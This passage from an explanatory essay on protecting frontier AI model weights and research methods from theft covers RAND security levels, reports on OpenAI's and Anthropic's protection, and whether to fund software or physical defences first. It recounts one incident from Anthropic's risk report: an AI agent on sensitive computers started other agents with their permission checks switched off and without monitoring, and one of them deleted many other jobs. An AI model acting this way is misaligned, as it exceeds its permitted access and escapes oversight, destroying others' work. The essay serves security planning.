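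The main defence is to divide the knowledge, so that few people know a whole method and few computers hold a description of it. This interferes with research, because researchers need to discuss their ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

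A thief who has the weights may be able to work out some of the methods behind them, so the researchers treat protecting the weights as necessary for protecting insights.

### How well the leading laboratories are protected

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to hackers working for China and other governments. Outlets including Hindustan Times (*OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, 2026) and ynet (*חשש בארה"ב*, 2026) repeated the story. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's security level 3, which is too low to reliably stop a skilled state operation.

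Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, since an outsider can't easily check who has access to a server or how well the alarms work. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report.

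Anthropic's own risk report supports the more important claim, that the company can't reliably stop a determined state. Its current protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days as out of scope, and says no frontier model developer, including itself, can yet stop them.

RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company that doesn't aim to stop sophisticated insiders may well fall just short of it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier developers at roughly level 3. Anthropic's objection therefore matters mainly for whether the company can stop criminals and its own staff.

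The risk report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, hardware login keys and a list of permitted programs. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six, so outsiders can't tell how well these controls work.

The report also describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. None of the agents were monitored, so staff found out only when one of the new agents deleted many other jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented this, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of sensitive machines, and an insider who wanted to steal the weights would look for gaps like these.

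Even an accurate level 3 rating may not last, because syndicates can now do things that required a state's specialists in 2024. A company could keep all its security measures from that year and no longer meet the definition of level 3.

### What to strengthen first

People who want better protection for weights disagree about whether to start with software or with buildings, hardware and staff. The best argument for software is that AI is making remote intrusion cheaper faster than it is any other route, while helping companies defend themselves. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August letter whose signatories think AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years. They call this "the defenders' window" and want companies to use it before attacks become more common and more complicated.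 Fixing software also makes many operations that combine routes harder, because most of them include some hacking.

Nevo is less confident that AI will favour defenders, because an attacker can use a new tool immediately, while a company has to test it, get approval and install it on important systems without breaking anything. His proposed programme covers software too, but he wants the US government to start work now on secure chips, staff vetting and data centres, because protecting AI from the most capable states would take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need the highest levels of security to plan buildings, staff programmes and supply-chain checks now, even if they won't finish them for years.

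These positions can be reconciled because they concern different deadlines. Suppose a company expects to need protection against top state attackers by 2031. If a suitable building takes four years and a major software programme takes one, the company must start the building by 2027 but could leave that software programme until 2030. The company also needs to start fixing the software that a criminal could exploit today. It should therefore begin both the building and these fixes now, the building because it takes so long and the fixes because the software is already vulnerable.

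They still compete for money and experienced security staff. How much to spend on software depends partly on how long its benefits last. In the earlier example, remote intrusion originally cost $1.8 million in labour and $0.2 million in other expenses. The table shows what happens if the company makes the attacker spend ten times as much on labour alone, or ten times as much on everything.

| What the defence multiplies by ten | Cost if AI makes labour 10 times cheaper | Cost if AI makes labour 100 times cheaper |
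|---|---|---|
| Labour only | $2 million | $0.38 million |
| Labour and everything else | $3.8 million | $2.18 million |

A defence that only makes the attacker work harder loses most of its value as AI improves. A defence lasts longer if it also forces the attacker to get something AI can't provide, such as a physical key or a second person's approval. Many software projects can do this, so physical security isn't the only kind of defence that lasts. Removing a program from the internet may be worth more than making it ten times harder to hack.

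Small tests can reduce the risk of starting a long project with the wrong design. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino recommend testing the cost and effectiveness of strong protection at a small secure site that runs models. They also want the government to use AI to test and defend networks, rather than choosing between the two priorities. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had built a prototype of how its main workflows and infrastructure would look under extreme security practices. Such a prototype can show which measures slow researchers down before the company commits to a building.

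The fear of losing speed may be a bigger obstacle than the disagreement over priorities. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that better protection would require companies to isolate systems, control their supply chains more strictly and limit staff access, which could slow AI development. A company that does this alone may fall behind its rivals. It also wouldn't bear most of the harm from a theft, as Nevo points out, so it has too little reason to pay for protection. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Requiring the same protection of every laboratory would at least remove the disadvantage of acting before rivals do.

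The cheapest-path calculation suggests that a laboratory near level 3 should fix its most exposed software first, until remote intrusion costs an attacker about as much as recruiting an insider. After that, it has to raise the cost of both together. Meanwhile, it can begin slow work that costs little at the start, such as choosing a site, agreeing on chip features with suppliers and designing a vetting programme. If its most valuable secret is a training method rather than a set of weights, it should start with the people who know that method.
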